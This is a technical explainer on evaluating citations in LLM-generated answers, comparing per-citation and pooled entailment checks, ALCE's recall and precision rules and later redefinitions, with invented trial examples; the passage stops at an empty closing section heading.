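# Checking Cited Sources Separately or Together: Per-Citation and Pooled Entailment Scoring

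## What does it mean to check a sentence against its sources separately or together?

Many systems built on large language models answer questions in prose and attach citations to their sentences, usually bracketed numbers that point to web pages or shorter passages. A citation check tests whether the cited material supports the sentence that carries the citation. People can do this by reading, but human evaluation is expensive and hard to reproduce. *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduced ALCE, a benchmark that uses a model to check citations.

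Citations fail often enough to need checking. In early 2023, annotators for *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) read answers from four commercial search engines and found that the citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. Those systems are long out of date, so the figure doesn't measure how well today's products cite.

When a sentence cites two or more sources, a checker can test it in two ways. A per-citation check tests the sentence against each source alone and then combines the verdicts. A pooled check joins the sources into one text and tests the sentence once against the whole. The two checks can return opposite verdicts on the same sentence with the same sources. This choice comes up often. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and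 found that 64% of them allow several citations per claim. Models differ in how often they give several citations. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), which covers citations to segments of audio and video, counts 58 outputs with several citations among 225 from Gemini-2.5-Flash, and only 5 among 136 from Qwen3-Omni-Instruct.

### Premise, hypothesis and verdict

The vocabulary comes from natural language inference (NLI), a task researchers studied long before chatbots gave citations. The premise is the text that serves as evidence, and the hypothesis is the sentence being tested. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) reproduces a working definition of entailment from early annotation guidelines: the premise entails the hypothesis if a human reading the premise would typically infer that the hypothesis is most likely true.

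The guidelines add some conditions that also apply to citations. The hypothesis must follow in full, so a single detail that the reader cannot infer makes the answer "no". Entailment runs only from premise to hypothesis, so the premise may contain any amount of material that the hypothesis leaves out. The reader may also use common knowledge, such as the fact that a company has a CEO or that a country's president is a citizen of it.

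*Max-Cosine Matching Based Neural Models for Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2017) gives the usual labels for how two texts relate: entailment, contradiction (the premise implies that the hypothesis is false) and neutral (the texts are unrelated). Citation checks commonly merge contradiction and neutral into a single "not supported" label. This loses information, since a source that refutes a sentence is a worse citation than one on another topic, but it leaves a simple yes/no test. The function φ(premise, hypothesis) represents this test and equals 1 when the judge finds entailment and 0 otherwise.

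Two kinds of judge commonly serve as φ. The first is an NLI model, a classifier trained on pairs of texts labeled for entailment. The one in *Attributed Question Answering* (2022) is an 11-billion-parameter version of the language model T5, further trained on NLI datasets. It gives a probability that the premise entails the hypothesis, and the researchers count 0.5 or more as a yes, so a verdict of 1 can stand for a probability of 0.51 or 0.99. The second is an LLM judge, a general language model prompted with the sources, the sentence and instructions to rate the support. *CiteEval* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) compares several citation metrics, some of which use a T5 model as the judge and others GPT-4o. Separate and pooled checking are defined the same way for either kind of judge.

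### The AIS standard

Many citation checks are attempts to automate "attributable to identified sources" (AIS), a standard for human raters that Hannah Rashkin and colleagues proposed in 2021. Under this standard, a statement s is attributable to a set of sources A if a generic hearer would affirm the sentence "According to A, s". The rater's verdict is binary and depends on context. For instance, a rater cannot judge "It establishes the concept of inertia", an example from Xu and colleagues, without knowing what "it" refers to.

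AIS measures whether a source supports a sentence, but a source can support a sentence and still be wrong. For this reason, *RARR* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2022) avoids the term "fact-checking" for its system. The system finds evidence for text that a model has already written and edits the text to agree with that evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the evidence is correct.

A is a set, and "According to A, s" does not require any single member of A to support the whole statement. Read literally, then, AIS is a pooled standard. Xu and colleagues write it as an NLI test with the concatenation of all cited sources as the premise. ALCE's test of whether a sentence has full support takes the same form.

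Automatic metrics have not always checked a sentence against its sources together. In the *RARR* experiments, annotators judged each sentence against the whole evidence report, which could hold up to five snippets. The automatic score that Gao and colleagues used while developing the system was instead the highest entailment probability for any single snippet. A sentence that needs two snippets can therefore get full credit from the annotators but a low automatic score. Other metrics check citations separately by design, such as AttrScore, which, as Xu and colleagues describe it, labels each citation independently as attributable, extrapolatory or contradictory.

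Human evaluations can also collect both kinds of judgement as separate answers. In Liu and colleagues' study, annotators rated whether each citation gave full, partial or no support to its sentence. For sentences with several citations, they also judged whether the cited pages collectively gave full support. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) also separates the two judgements. Raters first evaluate the sentence by deciding whether the sources "together support all information in the sentence". They then evaluate the citations by ticking each one whose source supports some of that information, even if another citation covers the same information. Much of the confusion about automatic metrics comes from using one kind of answer in place of the other.

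Xu and colleagues object to entailment as the standard for citations because a sentence gets the highest score whenever its cited sources entail it, even if the cited source is a science-fiction film script and the retrieved passages included a physics book. They also point to sentences that have no source to check, such as a restatement of the user's question. Their annotators traced 87.0% of statements to the retrieved passages and the rest to the question, earlier parts of the answer or the model's stored knowledge. Liu and colleagues were stricter and required a source for every statement about the external world, even one as obvious as "The Pope is Catholic".

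Xu and colleagues collected human judgements of single statements. A pooled entailment score from a T5 model had a correlation of 0.41 with those judgements, compared with 0.73 for their own metric, which also uses the question, the full answer and the uncited passages. The comparison favours their metric because the raters' guidelines reflect the same principles. Still, 0.41 is low enough to suggest that entailment captures only part of what careful readers want from a citation.

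### The two schemes on one example

The trials and numbers in this example are invented. Source 1 contains the line "The Harlow trial enrolled 412 patients," and Source 2 contains "The Denby trial enrolled 280 patients." A model writes, "The Harlow trial enrolled more patients than the Denby trial [1][2]."

A reader with both sources would accept the sentence. The only added step is knowing that 412 is greater than 280, which the entailment guidelines allow as common knowledge. A reader with only one source couldn't check the comparison, because source 1 doesn't give the size of the Denby trial and source 2 doesn't give Harlow's.

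Let s be a sentence with citations c₁ to cₙ, where n is at least 1. A per-citation check runs φ once per source, producing n verdicts. It then needs a rule to combine them into one score, and this section defines three common ones. A pooled check runs φ once, using all the sources joined end to end (written with "+") as the premise.

| Scheme | Score for the sentence | Harlow–Denby example |
|---|---|---|
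| Per-citation, "all" rule | the smallest of φ(c₁, s), …, φ(cₙ, s) | 0 |
| Per-citation, "any" rule | the largest of φ(c₁, s), …, φ(cₙ, s) | 0 |
| Per-citation, "mean" rule | the average of φ(c₁, s), …, φ(cₙ, s) | 0 |
| Pooled | φ(c₁ + … + cₙ, s) | 1 |

Since φ(c₁, s) = 0 and φ(c₂, s) = 0, the smallest verdict, the largest verdict and the average are all 0, so the sentence fails under all three rules. The joined text gives φ(c₁ + c₂, s) = 1, because the sentence can be shown to be sound only when both enrolment figures are in the same premise.

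The "all" rule returns 1 only if every source is sufficient alone. The "any" rule returns 1 if at least one is. The "mean" rule returns the fraction of citations that are sufficient alone, so it describes the citations more than the sentence. A score of 0.5 does not mean that the sentence is half supported. The automatic score in *RARR* resembles the "any" rule but takes the largest probability instead of the largest yes/no verdict. For a sentence with a single citation, all four scores are equal.

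### Why the pooled check should accept the most

Suppose that whenever a premise p entails h, so that φ(p, h) = 1, adding text before or after p leaves φ at 1. The schemes then fall into a fixed order.

If every source entails the sentence, at least one does, so whenever "all" gives 1, "any" gives 1 too. If at least one source, say cⱼ, entails the sentence, then the pooled premise consists of cⱼ with other text around it, and by the assumption it entails the sentence as well. Hence

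all ≤ any ≤ pooled

for every sentence and every set of citations. The mean lies between "all" and "any", as an average always lies between the smallest and the largest of its terms.

Under the assumption, the "any" rule and the pooled check differ only when "any" gives 0 and pooled gives 1, which means that no source entails the sentence alone but all of them together do. This case is called joint support, and the Harlow sentence is an example. The "all" rule differs from "any" for an unrelated reason, which is that at least one citation on the sentence is sufficient alone and at least one other is not.

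The assumption always holds in classical logic, though with an odd consequence. Contradictory premises entail everything, so a pool containing a contradiction would "support" any sentence. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026), a study of whether stated premises entail the claims drawn from them, avoids this problem by using only satisfiable premise sets, meaning sets whose members can all be true at once. There is no guarantee that a handful of web pages meets this condition.

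Entailment in the everyday sense is looser, and here the assumption can fail even for a perfect reader. Suppose the invented example also has a source 3, a correction notice: "The figure of 412 for the Harlow trial counted people screened; 265 enrolled." Source 1 alone makes the sentence "The Harlow trial enrolled 412 patients [1][3]" most likely true, so the "any" rule gives 1. Someone who had read both sources would reject the sentence, so the pooled check gives 0. The pooled score is better here, even though it is lower than the "any" score, contrary to the assumption. This can happen because the definition only requires the sentence to be "most likely true", and new evidence can make a likely thing unlikely.

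Real judges also break the assumption by making mistakes. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (2026) lists self-inconsistency and sensitivity to irrelevant features, such as length, among the known failings of LLM judges. A pooled premise is longer than any of its parts, so a judge whose verdict shifts with length may accept a sentence against one source but reject it against the pool. An inconsistent judge can do the same even if the added text has no effect on it. With a real judge, a result of 0 from "any" and 1 from the pooled check is therefore good evidence of joint support but not proof, because one of the n + 1 verdicts may be wrong.

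### Four relations between a sentence and its sources

Joint support covers two different situations. Overall, a sentence can relate to its cited set in four basic ways. The table gives an invented sentence for each, plus a mixed case in which a sentence has one unnecessary citation. "Registry" is an additional source with the same figure for Harlow as source 1.

| Relation | Sentence and citations | All | Any | Mean | Pooled |
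|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each source suffices alone | Harlow enrolled 412 patients [1][registry] | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Each source supplies a part | Harlow enrolled 412 patients and Denby 280 [1][2] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The sentence must be inferred from several sources | Harlow enrolled more patients than Denby [1][2] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| The set is insufficient | Harlow ran for longer than Denby [1][2] | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
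| Mixed: one source suffices, the other is unnecessary | Harlow enrolled 412 patients [1][2] | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

When each source supports the whole sentence by itself, separate and pooled checks agree, and the extra citation adds confidence but no content. This case can be hard to recognise. *CoWriter* (2026), which describes a system for writing jointly with a language model, includes a rule to attach several references to the same words when all of them support those words, and to give each part of a sentence its own link when the parts come from different sources. Yet one of its examples of sources that converge on the same claim begins "Both trials reported". A report on one trial cannot show that both found the same thing, so taken strictly, that sentence needs the two sources together. It belongs in the second row of the table, not the first, because each source covers only its own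 trial's report.

When each source supports a different part of a sentence, the sentence is a conjunction of claims. Liu and colleagues give the standard example, a sentence on the health benefits of cycling in which one source covers cardiovascular health and the other covers lowered cholesterol. Each source gives partial support, meaning that it backs some of what the sentence states and leaves the rest open. In their example, each citation marker directly follows the words it supports, so a reader can match source to part. Often the markers are not placed this way. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* reports that, depending on the model, between 71% and 100% of outputs with several citations put them all at the end. A checker then has no indication of which source belongs to which part.

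Inference from several sources gives the same row of scores, 0, 0, 0 and 1, but the sentence has a different structure. "Harlow enrolled 412 patients and Denby 280" splits into two atomic claims, each stating one checkable fact and each entailed by a source. "Harlow enrolled more patients than Denby" is already atomic, so there is no part of it that source 1 could entail. Even the label "partial support" fits poorly here. Source 1 supplies the figure 412, which the reader needs to reach the claim, but the sentence doesn't state that figure, so source 1 supports none of its content. Two careful raters could well disagree on whether to apply the label.

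A single sentence can combine these relations. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* gives the example of a sentence saying that a video defines the convention that repulsive forces are positive, with one citation to the audio and one to the image. The study splits this sentence into two atomic claims. The audio alone establishes that the video defines a convention, while the two segments together establish that repulsive forces are positive. Strictly speaking, then, the relation is between each atomic claim and its sources, and a score for the whole sentence blends several relations.

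In the remaining case, the set is insufficient, and every scheme should return 0. A 0 can mean either that the claim has no basis or that its basis is in a source the writer did not cite. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* separates these possibilities for 230 claims that their stated premises did not entail. The researchers repeated the test with all the original premises of each problem in place of the cited ones, and 191 of the 230 claims (83.0%) passed. Most of the failures therefore occurred because the citation left out necessary premises that were available in the problem. The second test was possible because each problem comes with a short, complete list of premises. No such list exists for a sentence that cites two pages out of the whole web, so the 83% figure should not be applied to such sentences.

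## How do ALCE-style metrics use both checks?

ALCE gives each answer two citation scores, and both depend on the pooled check. Citation recall is the pooled check applied to every sentence. Citation precision scores each citation with up to three tests: the pooled check, a test of the citation alone, and a leave-one-out test, which repeats the pooled check without that citation.

Gao and colleagues judge entailment with TRUE, an NLI model based on T5. Its premise contains the title and text of each cited passage, one after another. The premise stays short because ALCE's passages have 100 words and a sentence may have at most three citations.

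### Recall and precision step by step

A sentence's recall is its pooled score, and an answer's recall is the average over its sentences. A sentence without a citation scores 0, even if it is only a friendly remark to the user. Gao and colleagues accepted this because almost every sentence that models wrote in reply to their questions contained information worth verifying.

The precision of a citation c on a sentence s takes three steps:

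1. If the sentence has recall 0, c scores 0.
2. Otherwise, the judge tests c alone. If φ(c, s) = 1, c scores 1.
3. If c fails alone, the judge tests the remaining citations without it. If they still entail s, c is "irrelevant" and scores 0. If they don't, the sentence needed c, and c scores 1.

The precision of an answer is the average over all its citations.

Step 1 is necessary because the leave-one-out test is uninformative for a sentence that fails the pooled check. If both of a sentence's citations link to pages on other topics, removing either one leaves a page that doesn't entail the sentence, so step 3 would treat both citations as needed and give them full credit.

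Step 2 keeps the metric from rejecting duplicate citations. If two sources each support the whole sentence, the sentence is still supported when either one is removed, so a leave-one-out test alone would reject both. Gao and colleagues wanted to allow such citations because human writers often cite several similar sources for credibility, and readers may welcome them on critical claims such as medical advice.

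### Five cases

The table reuses source 1 (Harlow), source 2 (Denby) and the registry (Harlow again) from the previous section's invented example. It adds a 150-patient Corran trial and three reviews. Review A covers Harlow and Denby, review B covers Denby and Corran, and review C covers Harlow and Corran. The scores assume a judge that makes no mistakes.

| Case | Sentence and citations | Recall | Score of each citation | Precision |
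|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two complementary sources | Harlow enrolled 412 patients and Denby 280 [1][2] | 1 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| Two copies of one part, plus the other part | Harlow enrolled 412 patients and Denby 280 [1][registry][2] | 1 | 0, 0, 1 | 1/3 |
| Three sources, any two of which suffice | Harlow enrolled 412 patients, Denby 280 and Corran 150 [A][B][C] | 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| One sufficient source plus padding | Harlow enrolled 412 patients [1][2] | 1 | 1, 0 | 1/2 |
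| An uncovered remainder | Harlow enrolled 412 patients, Denby 280 and Corran 150 [1][2] | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The complementary sources and the padding get the scores they should. In the sentence whose Harlow figure appears in two sources, source 1 fails alone because it lacks the Denby figure. The registry and source 2 still entail the sentence without source 1, so source 1 scores 0. The registry also scores 0, because it lacks the Denby figure too and source 1 can replace it. Either citation can be deleted without losing support for the sentence, but an editor who deleted both "irrelevant" citations would leave the Harlow figure with no source. With the three reviews, the same editor would delete every citation, even though the sentence has perfect recall.

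ALCE therefore scores two redundant citations 1 each if both support the whole sentence, but 0 each if both support only the same half. Its stated aim of allowing several similar sources is met only when each source is sufficient alone.

This fault can occur only when a jointly supported sentence has at least three citations, which is also ALCE's maximum. With two citations, removing one leaves only the other, so a citation can fail step 3 only if the other entails the sentence by itself, in which case the sentence isn't jointly supported. How often sentences have three citations depends on the writer. *WebCiteS* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) collected about 7,000 summaries of Chinese web search results, with citations chosen by human annotators. The summaries average 1.55 citations per sentence, so sentences with three or more are probably a minority. A model that attaches every plausible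 source will run into the problem more often.

Deng and colleagues object that ALCE overlooks sentences that draw partial support from different sources, because it relies on NLI models that recognise only full support. The objection is right about precision but less so about recall, which joins the passages so that such sentences can pass.

Xu and colleagues point out that a partly supportive citation gets the lowest precision score even if no better source exists, although it still helps a reader more than no citation would. In the table, sources 1 and 2 accurately support two of the three figures, but both score 0 because the writer added a third. That unsupported figure lowers recall as well as precision. By contrast, the precision rule in *WebCiteS* accepts a citation that entails at least one claim in the sentence and doesn't contradict the sentence, so it would count both as correct.

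### The rule for human annotators

Liu and colleagues could count partial support because their annotators labelled it directly. They define citation precision as

(F + P) / N

where N is the number of citations and F is the number that fully support their sentence. P counts the partially supporting citations that meet two conditions: the union of the citations fully supports the sentence, and no citation on the sentence does so alone. This "union rule" gives full credit to the complementary sources, to the two copies with the other part, and to the three reviews.

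Under the second condition, a citation that supports only part of a sentence gets no credit if another cited source supports all of it. Suppose "Harlow enrolled 412 patients and Denby 280" cites sources 1 and 2 and has a precision of 1. If the writer adds review A, which gives both figures, sources 1 and 2 no longer count and precision falls to 1/3, even though the sentence is now better supported. ALCE gives the same result.

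ALCE has an advantage on sentences that a reader must infer by combining sources. "Harlow enrolled more patients than Denby [1][2]" scores 1 in ALCE because neither source entails the sentence alone, so removing either citation leaves it unsupported. Under the union rule, both citations score 0 if the annotator decides that neither source gives partial support. Careful raters could disagree about that label here, and the leave-one-out test doesn't need it.

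Thirty-four annotators judged the output of the study's four search engines. Three people annotated each of 250 answers to measure agreement, and pairs agreed more than 82% of the time on every type of judgement. Across the engines, 74.5% of citations received credit. This figure includes partially supporting citations that met both conditions, so the share that were sufficient alone may be lower.

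| Engine (early 2023) | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7 | 89.5 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6 | 72.0 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7 | 72.7 |
| YouChat | 11.1 | 63.6 |

YouChat had very low recall but moderate precision because it often gave no citations, and an uncited sentence lowers recall without affecting precision. Liu and colleagues also found that engines with higher precision were rated less useful (a correlation of −0.96, though over only four engines). They suspect that engines such as Bing Chat copied closely from their sources, which makes citations accurate even when the copied text doesn't answer the question.

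### A redefinition of precision in 2024

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Capacity of Citation Generation by Large Language Models*, argued that ALCE penalises answers with many citations too heavily. In their version, a citation is relevant if it entails the sentence alone, or if some subset of the other citations entails the sentence only when this citation is added. Source 1 passes this "subset rule" when cited alongside the registry, because source 2 is insufficient alone but sufficient with source 1.

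They motivate the change with two references that contain the same information, which they say ALCE may wrongly judge irrelevant. The example holds only when both references support the same part of the sentence and another cited source supports the rest. If both references support the whole sentence, each passes ALCE's test of the citation alone. If neither does and there are no other citations, the sentence fails recall.

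Their printed formula also differs from their description. It requires that the citation and some subset of the others together entail the sentence, but it omits the condition that the subset must not entail the sentence on its own. Without that condition, the subset can be all the other citations, so every citation on a sentence with recall 1 counts as relevant, including padding. The description is therefore the better basis for an implementation.

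The table compares four ways to score precision. For validation, Gao and colleagues also had human annotators score citations by a looser rule than the union rule. This rule gives a citation a score of 1 if its sentence has recall 1 and the citation fully or partially supports the sentence, whatever the other citations contain. The last two rows are new, and both use the sentence "Harlow enrolled 412 patients and Denby 280", with review A as the sufficient source.

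| Case | ALCE | ALCE's annotators | Union rule | Subset rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two complementary sources | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two copies of one part, plus the other part | 1/3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Three sources, any two of which suffice | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One sufficient source plus padding | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| An uncovered remainder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A sufficient source plus a source for one part | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
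| A sufficient source plus a source for each part | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

All four rules treat complementary sources, padding and the uncovered remainder the same way. They differ on whether a source that covers part of a sentence deserves credit when other sources cover the same part. Qian and colleagues think the answer depends on whether the user prefers concise or comprehensive citations, and they report both scores. In the last two rows, the subset rule oddly gives source 1 no credit when it is cited with review A, but full credit once source 2 is added.

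The subset rule can require many more tests than ALCE, because n citations have 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty subsets. ALCE needs at most 2n + 1 tests: one on the pool, n on single citations and n with one citation removed. For five citations, the subset rule can take up to 31 tests, while ALCE takes at most 11. For three citations, both maximums are 7 and the tests are identical, so the subset rule would add no calls to the judge within ALCE's limit of three citations.

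Qian and colleagues scored the same answers both ways, with TRUE as the judge. The precision of GPT-3.5 on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, was 51.87 by ALCE's definition and 67.57 by theirs. On ELI5, which has "how" and "why" questions from Reddit, the scores were 24.87 and 47.24. These gaps don't necessarily measure how much ALCE's definition underestimates precision.

Results on a third dataset, WebGLM-QA, make that reading doubtful. A citation that scores 1 in ALCE should also score 1 under the subset rule. Such a citation either supports the statement alone, which both rules accept, or the other citations support the statement only when it is included, which makes them the kind of subset the rule looks for. The redefined precision should therefore never be lower than ALCE's. Yet it is lower on WebGLM-QA for all six models that the researchers fine-tuned. Llama-2-7B, for example,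 scores 75.94 on the redefined precision and 79.84 on ALCE's.

The computation must differ from the description in some detail. The difference may be in the averaging, since ALCE averages within each answer first and Qian and colleagues describe an average over all citations in the dataset. Or the subset symbol in their formula may mean a proper subset, which would exclude the full set of remaining citations, so two complementary sources would both fail. Either difference would also affect the gaps on ASQA and ELI5.

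### Scores from 2023

ALCE's first results are now mainly of historical interest. The model listed as ChatGPT is the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and Vicuna-13B is an early open model trained to follow instructions. Answers in QAMPARI, ALCE's third dataset, are lists, such as the films in which an actor appears, and each item counts as a statement. Each table cell gives recall, then precision.

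| System | ASQA | QAMPARI | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with five passages | 73.6 / 72.5 | 20.5 / 20.9 | 51.1 / 50.0 |
| ChatGPT, best of four answers | 84.8 / 81.6 | 21.2 / 21.4 | 69.3 / 67.8 |
| ChatGPT without passages, citations added later | 26.7 / 26.7 | 10.0 / 10.0 | 15.5 / 15.5 |
| Vicuna-13B with three passages | 51.1 / 50.1 | 12.5 / 13.4 | 15.6 / 19.6 |

Recall and precision are close in every row, partly because ALCE counts a citation as precise only if its sentence passes recall, so the two scores tend to rise and fall together. They are identical in the row where ChatGPT answered without passages and a retrieval program attached the single best-matching passage to each sentence. When a sentence has only one citation, the pooled check and the check of that citation alone are the same, so precision must equal recall. The leave-one-out test can affect precision only when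 a sentence has several citations.

High citation scores are also easy to get by copying. Gao and colleagues submitted the first two sentences of the top retrieved passage as the answer, citing that passage, and scored 98.7 for both recall and precision on ASQA. The copied text contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT, so ALCE reports correctness and fluency alongside the citation scores.

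### How well the scores match human judgement

To validate the metrics, Gao and colleagues hired annotators through Surge AI. They sampled 100 examples from ASQA and ELI5 and collected judgements on three systems: ChatGPT with five passages, its best-of-four version, and Vicuna-13B. For recall, annotators saw a sentence with all its cited passages and decided whether these fully supported it. For precision, they saw the sentence with one passage at a time.

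ALCE's average scores are close to the human ones. On ASQA, annotators gave ChatGPT 74.7 for recall and 76.6 for precision, while ALCE gave it 75.3 and 74.4. The human and automatic scores also rank the three systems in the same order on both datasets, although three systems have only six possible orders. ALCE's precision scores are lower than the human ones in five of the six comparisons, by at most 2.2 points, and equal in the sixth. This is consistent with a metric that fails to count some useful citations.

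The largest discrepancy is for the best-of-four system, which samples four answers and keeps the one with the highest automatic recall. On ASQA, this selection raised ALCE's recall by 8.6 points but human-judged recall by only 4.6. Nearly half of the gain came from answers that the automatic judge accepted but people did not, which is a concern for training rewards built on ALCE.

ALCE's judgments match human judgments less closely on individual items than on average, because averaging cancels errors in opposite directions. Gao and colleagues measured item-level agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They also computed how often ALCE matched the human answers, which they treated as correct.

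| Measure | Citation recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.698 | 0.525 |
| Accuracy | 85.1% | 77.6% |
| Share of human-identified problems that ALCE found | 82.3% | 75.6% |
| Share of ALCE's flags that annotators confirmed | 84.2% | 66.1% |

In the lower rows, the "problem" for recall is a sentence with insufficient citations, and the "problem" for precision is an irrelevant citation. In about a third of the cases where ALCE flagged a citation as irrelevant, annotators disagreed.

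If the precision percentages all refer to the same citations, they imply that annotators judged roughly 35% of the citations irrelevant and that ALCE wrongly flagged about 21% of the ones annotators credited. That 35% seems high for citations that contribute nothing to an otherwise supported sentence, so "irrelevant" probably covers every citation that scored 0, including those on sentences that failed recall. If so, the 66.1% reflects mistakes in both the pooled check and the leave-one-out test, and the data don't separate the two.

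Gao and colleagues attribute the false flags to the NLI model, which can't detect partial support. In an appendix, they acknowledge that ALCE will wrongly penalise a citation that entails part of a sentence when the other citations entail that part too. They note that the union rule avoids this, but they knew of no model that could judge partial support automatically. They prompted ChatGPT to do it, with poor results, and left the problem to future work. Because they used a 2023 model, those results are little evidence about current ones.

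This explanation covers only some of the cases. The zeros for the two copies and the three reviews come from the leave-one-out rule, and even a yes/no judge that never made a mistake would produce them. The subset rule corrects both cases using only yes/no verdicts. When one source is sufficient and the other supports only part of the claim, the subset rule also gives 1/2, and matching the annotators requires a judge that recognises partial support. This case takes only two citations, so it may well be the more common source of disagreement. ALCE agrees with the union rule here but differs from its own annotators, which makes the result hard to call a plain error. Some of the shortfall in kappa therefore comes from a difference between two definitions of a good citation.

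Xu and colleagues tested the same metrics on newer models and found a much weaker relation to human judgement. Their test set has 1,000 answers from GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Llama 3. Annotators rated the citations on each statement from 1 to 5, and the researchers averaged the ratings for each answer. ALCE's recall correlated with these averages at 0.223 and its precision at 0.170. When the researchers computed precision for each statement before averaging, its correlation rose to 0.256.

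These figures aren't comparable with the kappas. Annotators in the earlier study judged only support, whereas the 1-to-5 ratings also reflected redundant citations and the credibility of sources. Also, 62.0% of the ratings were at or near the maximum of 5, and correlations tend to be lower when most answers have similar ratings.

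## Which valid sentences does separate checking reject?

A strict per-citation check credits a source only if that source entails the whole sentence, so it rejects every sentence with joint support. Many of these sentences usefully compare, add or connect facts from different sources. The invented sentences below are all valid, but each scores 0 under the "all", "any" and "mean" rules.

| Kind | Source 1 | Source 2 | Sentence citing both | Splits into single-source claims? |
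|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | Harlow enrolled 412 patients | Denby enrolled 280 patients | Harlow enrolled 412 patients and Denby 280 | Yes |
| Comparison | Harlow enrolled 412 patients | Denby enrolled 280 patients | Harlow enrolled more patients than Denby | No |
| Total | Harlow enrolled 412 patients | Denby enrolled 280 patients | Harlow and Denby enrolled 692 patients in total | No |
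| Inference through a shared entity | Dr Osei led the Harlow trial | Harlow enrolled 412 patients | The trial that Dr Osei led enrolled 412 patients | Only after rewriting |
| Change over time | Harlow had 14 sites in 2021 | Harlow had 22 sites in 2023 | Harlow had eight more sites in 2023 than in 2021 | No |
| Generalisation over studies | Harlow found fewer relapses on the drug | Denby found fewer relapses on the drug | Both trials found fewer relapses on the drug | Yes, with this wording |

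The last column matters because claim splitting, a common remedy, works only when each part of the sentence follows from one source.

### Which kinds can be split

A conjunction can be split into parts, each supported by a different source. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024) call this kind of sentence a "union" in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?*, which introduced CAQA, a benchmark generated from a database of linked facts. In one of their examples, a sentence says that Rick Scott attended two universities, and each source mentions one of them. Liu and colleagues, whose sentence on cycling has the same structure, argue that systems shouldn't lose credit for combining sources in this way.

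No single source can establish any part of a comparison. *SemEval-2023 Task 7* (Jullien, Valentino and colleagues, 2023) describes NLI4CT, a dataset of 2,400 statements about breast cancer trial reports, whose writers had many opportunities to make comparisons. Cancer-trial specialists received two reports at a time and wrote true statements about one or both, then altered each statement to make it false. A claim that one trial recorded more cases of anaemia than another, for example, would need both reports.

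Judging NLI4CT statements was hard for systems in early 2023, even with all the relevant reports in the premise. The best system reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.856. Most did not significantly beat the 0.667 that a system gets by always answering "entailed". These scores mix statements about one trial with statements about two, so they don't show how much harder the two-trial statements were.

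Totals are also hard to split, since the figure 692 appears in neither source. It also assumes that nobody took part in both trials, which most readers would probably accept. A real query given by Liu and colleagues, how many Grammys Beyoncé has without Destiny's Child, may need similar arithmetic. If one page gives her career total and another gives the number she won with the group, the answer is the first number minus the second.

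A sentence that links two facts through a shared entity can often be rewritten as two claims with one source each. "The trial that Dr Osei led enrolled 412 patients" doesn't name the Harlow trial, so the sentence states neither source's claim. "Dr Osei led the Harlow trial [1], which enrolled 412 patients [2]" names the trial and states both. In a real example from Hu and colleagues, the sentence gives Pashto and Dari as the official languages of Mohammad Najibullah's country. One source says he was president of Afghanistan, and the other lists Afghanistan's languages.

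Whether such a sentence needs both sources can depend on what the reader already knows. *Citation Failure* (Buchmann and Gurevych, 2025) uses a question about the date of a coup in the capital of the DR Congo. One document says that Kinshasa is the capital, and another reports a coup there on 28 March 2004. A reader who already knows the capital needs only the second document. Entailment guidelines allow common knowledge, so two careful raters could disagree about whether this is joint support. They would be less likely to disagree about the sentence on Dr Osei, because few readers know who led a particular trial.

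Changes over time are comparisons between dates, so they can't be split either. Buchmann and Gurevych include questions about the time between two events, taken from NeoQA, a dataset of synthetic news articles.

Whether a generalisation can be checked one source at a time depends on its wording. "Both trials found fewer relapses on the drug" can be split into one claim per trial. "Trials consistently find fewer relapses on the drug" can't be split this way, and since two trials aren't enough to establish it, a pooled check should reject it too. In a *CoWriter* example, "Multiple trials confirmed the vaccine's efficacy against severe disease", only the words after "confirmed" are linked to the two sources. Each trial could support those words alone, but "multiple trials" needs both sources and has no link.

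### The ceiling on a strict score

Suppose that a perfect system writes N sentences, all fully supported by their citations, and that a share m of them need joint support. A strict per-citation check with a perfect judge gives 0 to each of those mN sentences. The other (1 − m)N sentences can score at most 1 each, so the average satisfies

score ≤ [mN × 0 + (1 − m)N × 1] / N = 1 − m

With m = 0.2, the perfect system can't score above 0.8 under separate checking, while a pooled check would give it 1. Its score may be even lower under the "all" and "mean" rules, which also penalise unnecessary citations on the other sentences.

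Averaging over citations instead of sentences lowers the ceiling further, because a jointly supported sentence has at least two citations. If 80 sentences have one citation each and 20 have two, only 80 of the 120 citations are sufficient alone, so the ceiling is 67%. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025), which tests each claim against every cited source independently, uses a metric of this type. *MAVIS* (2025) gives a partly supporting citation 0.5 in its precision score. If every source of a jointly supported sentence received that half credit, the ceiling would rise to 1 − m/2, or 0.9.

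The ceiling can also reverse a ranking. A system that never combines sources and gets 10% of its sentences wrong scores 0.9, higher than the perfect system's 0.8. Any system that writes only single-source sentences and has an error rate below m will outscore the perfect system.

### What is known about m

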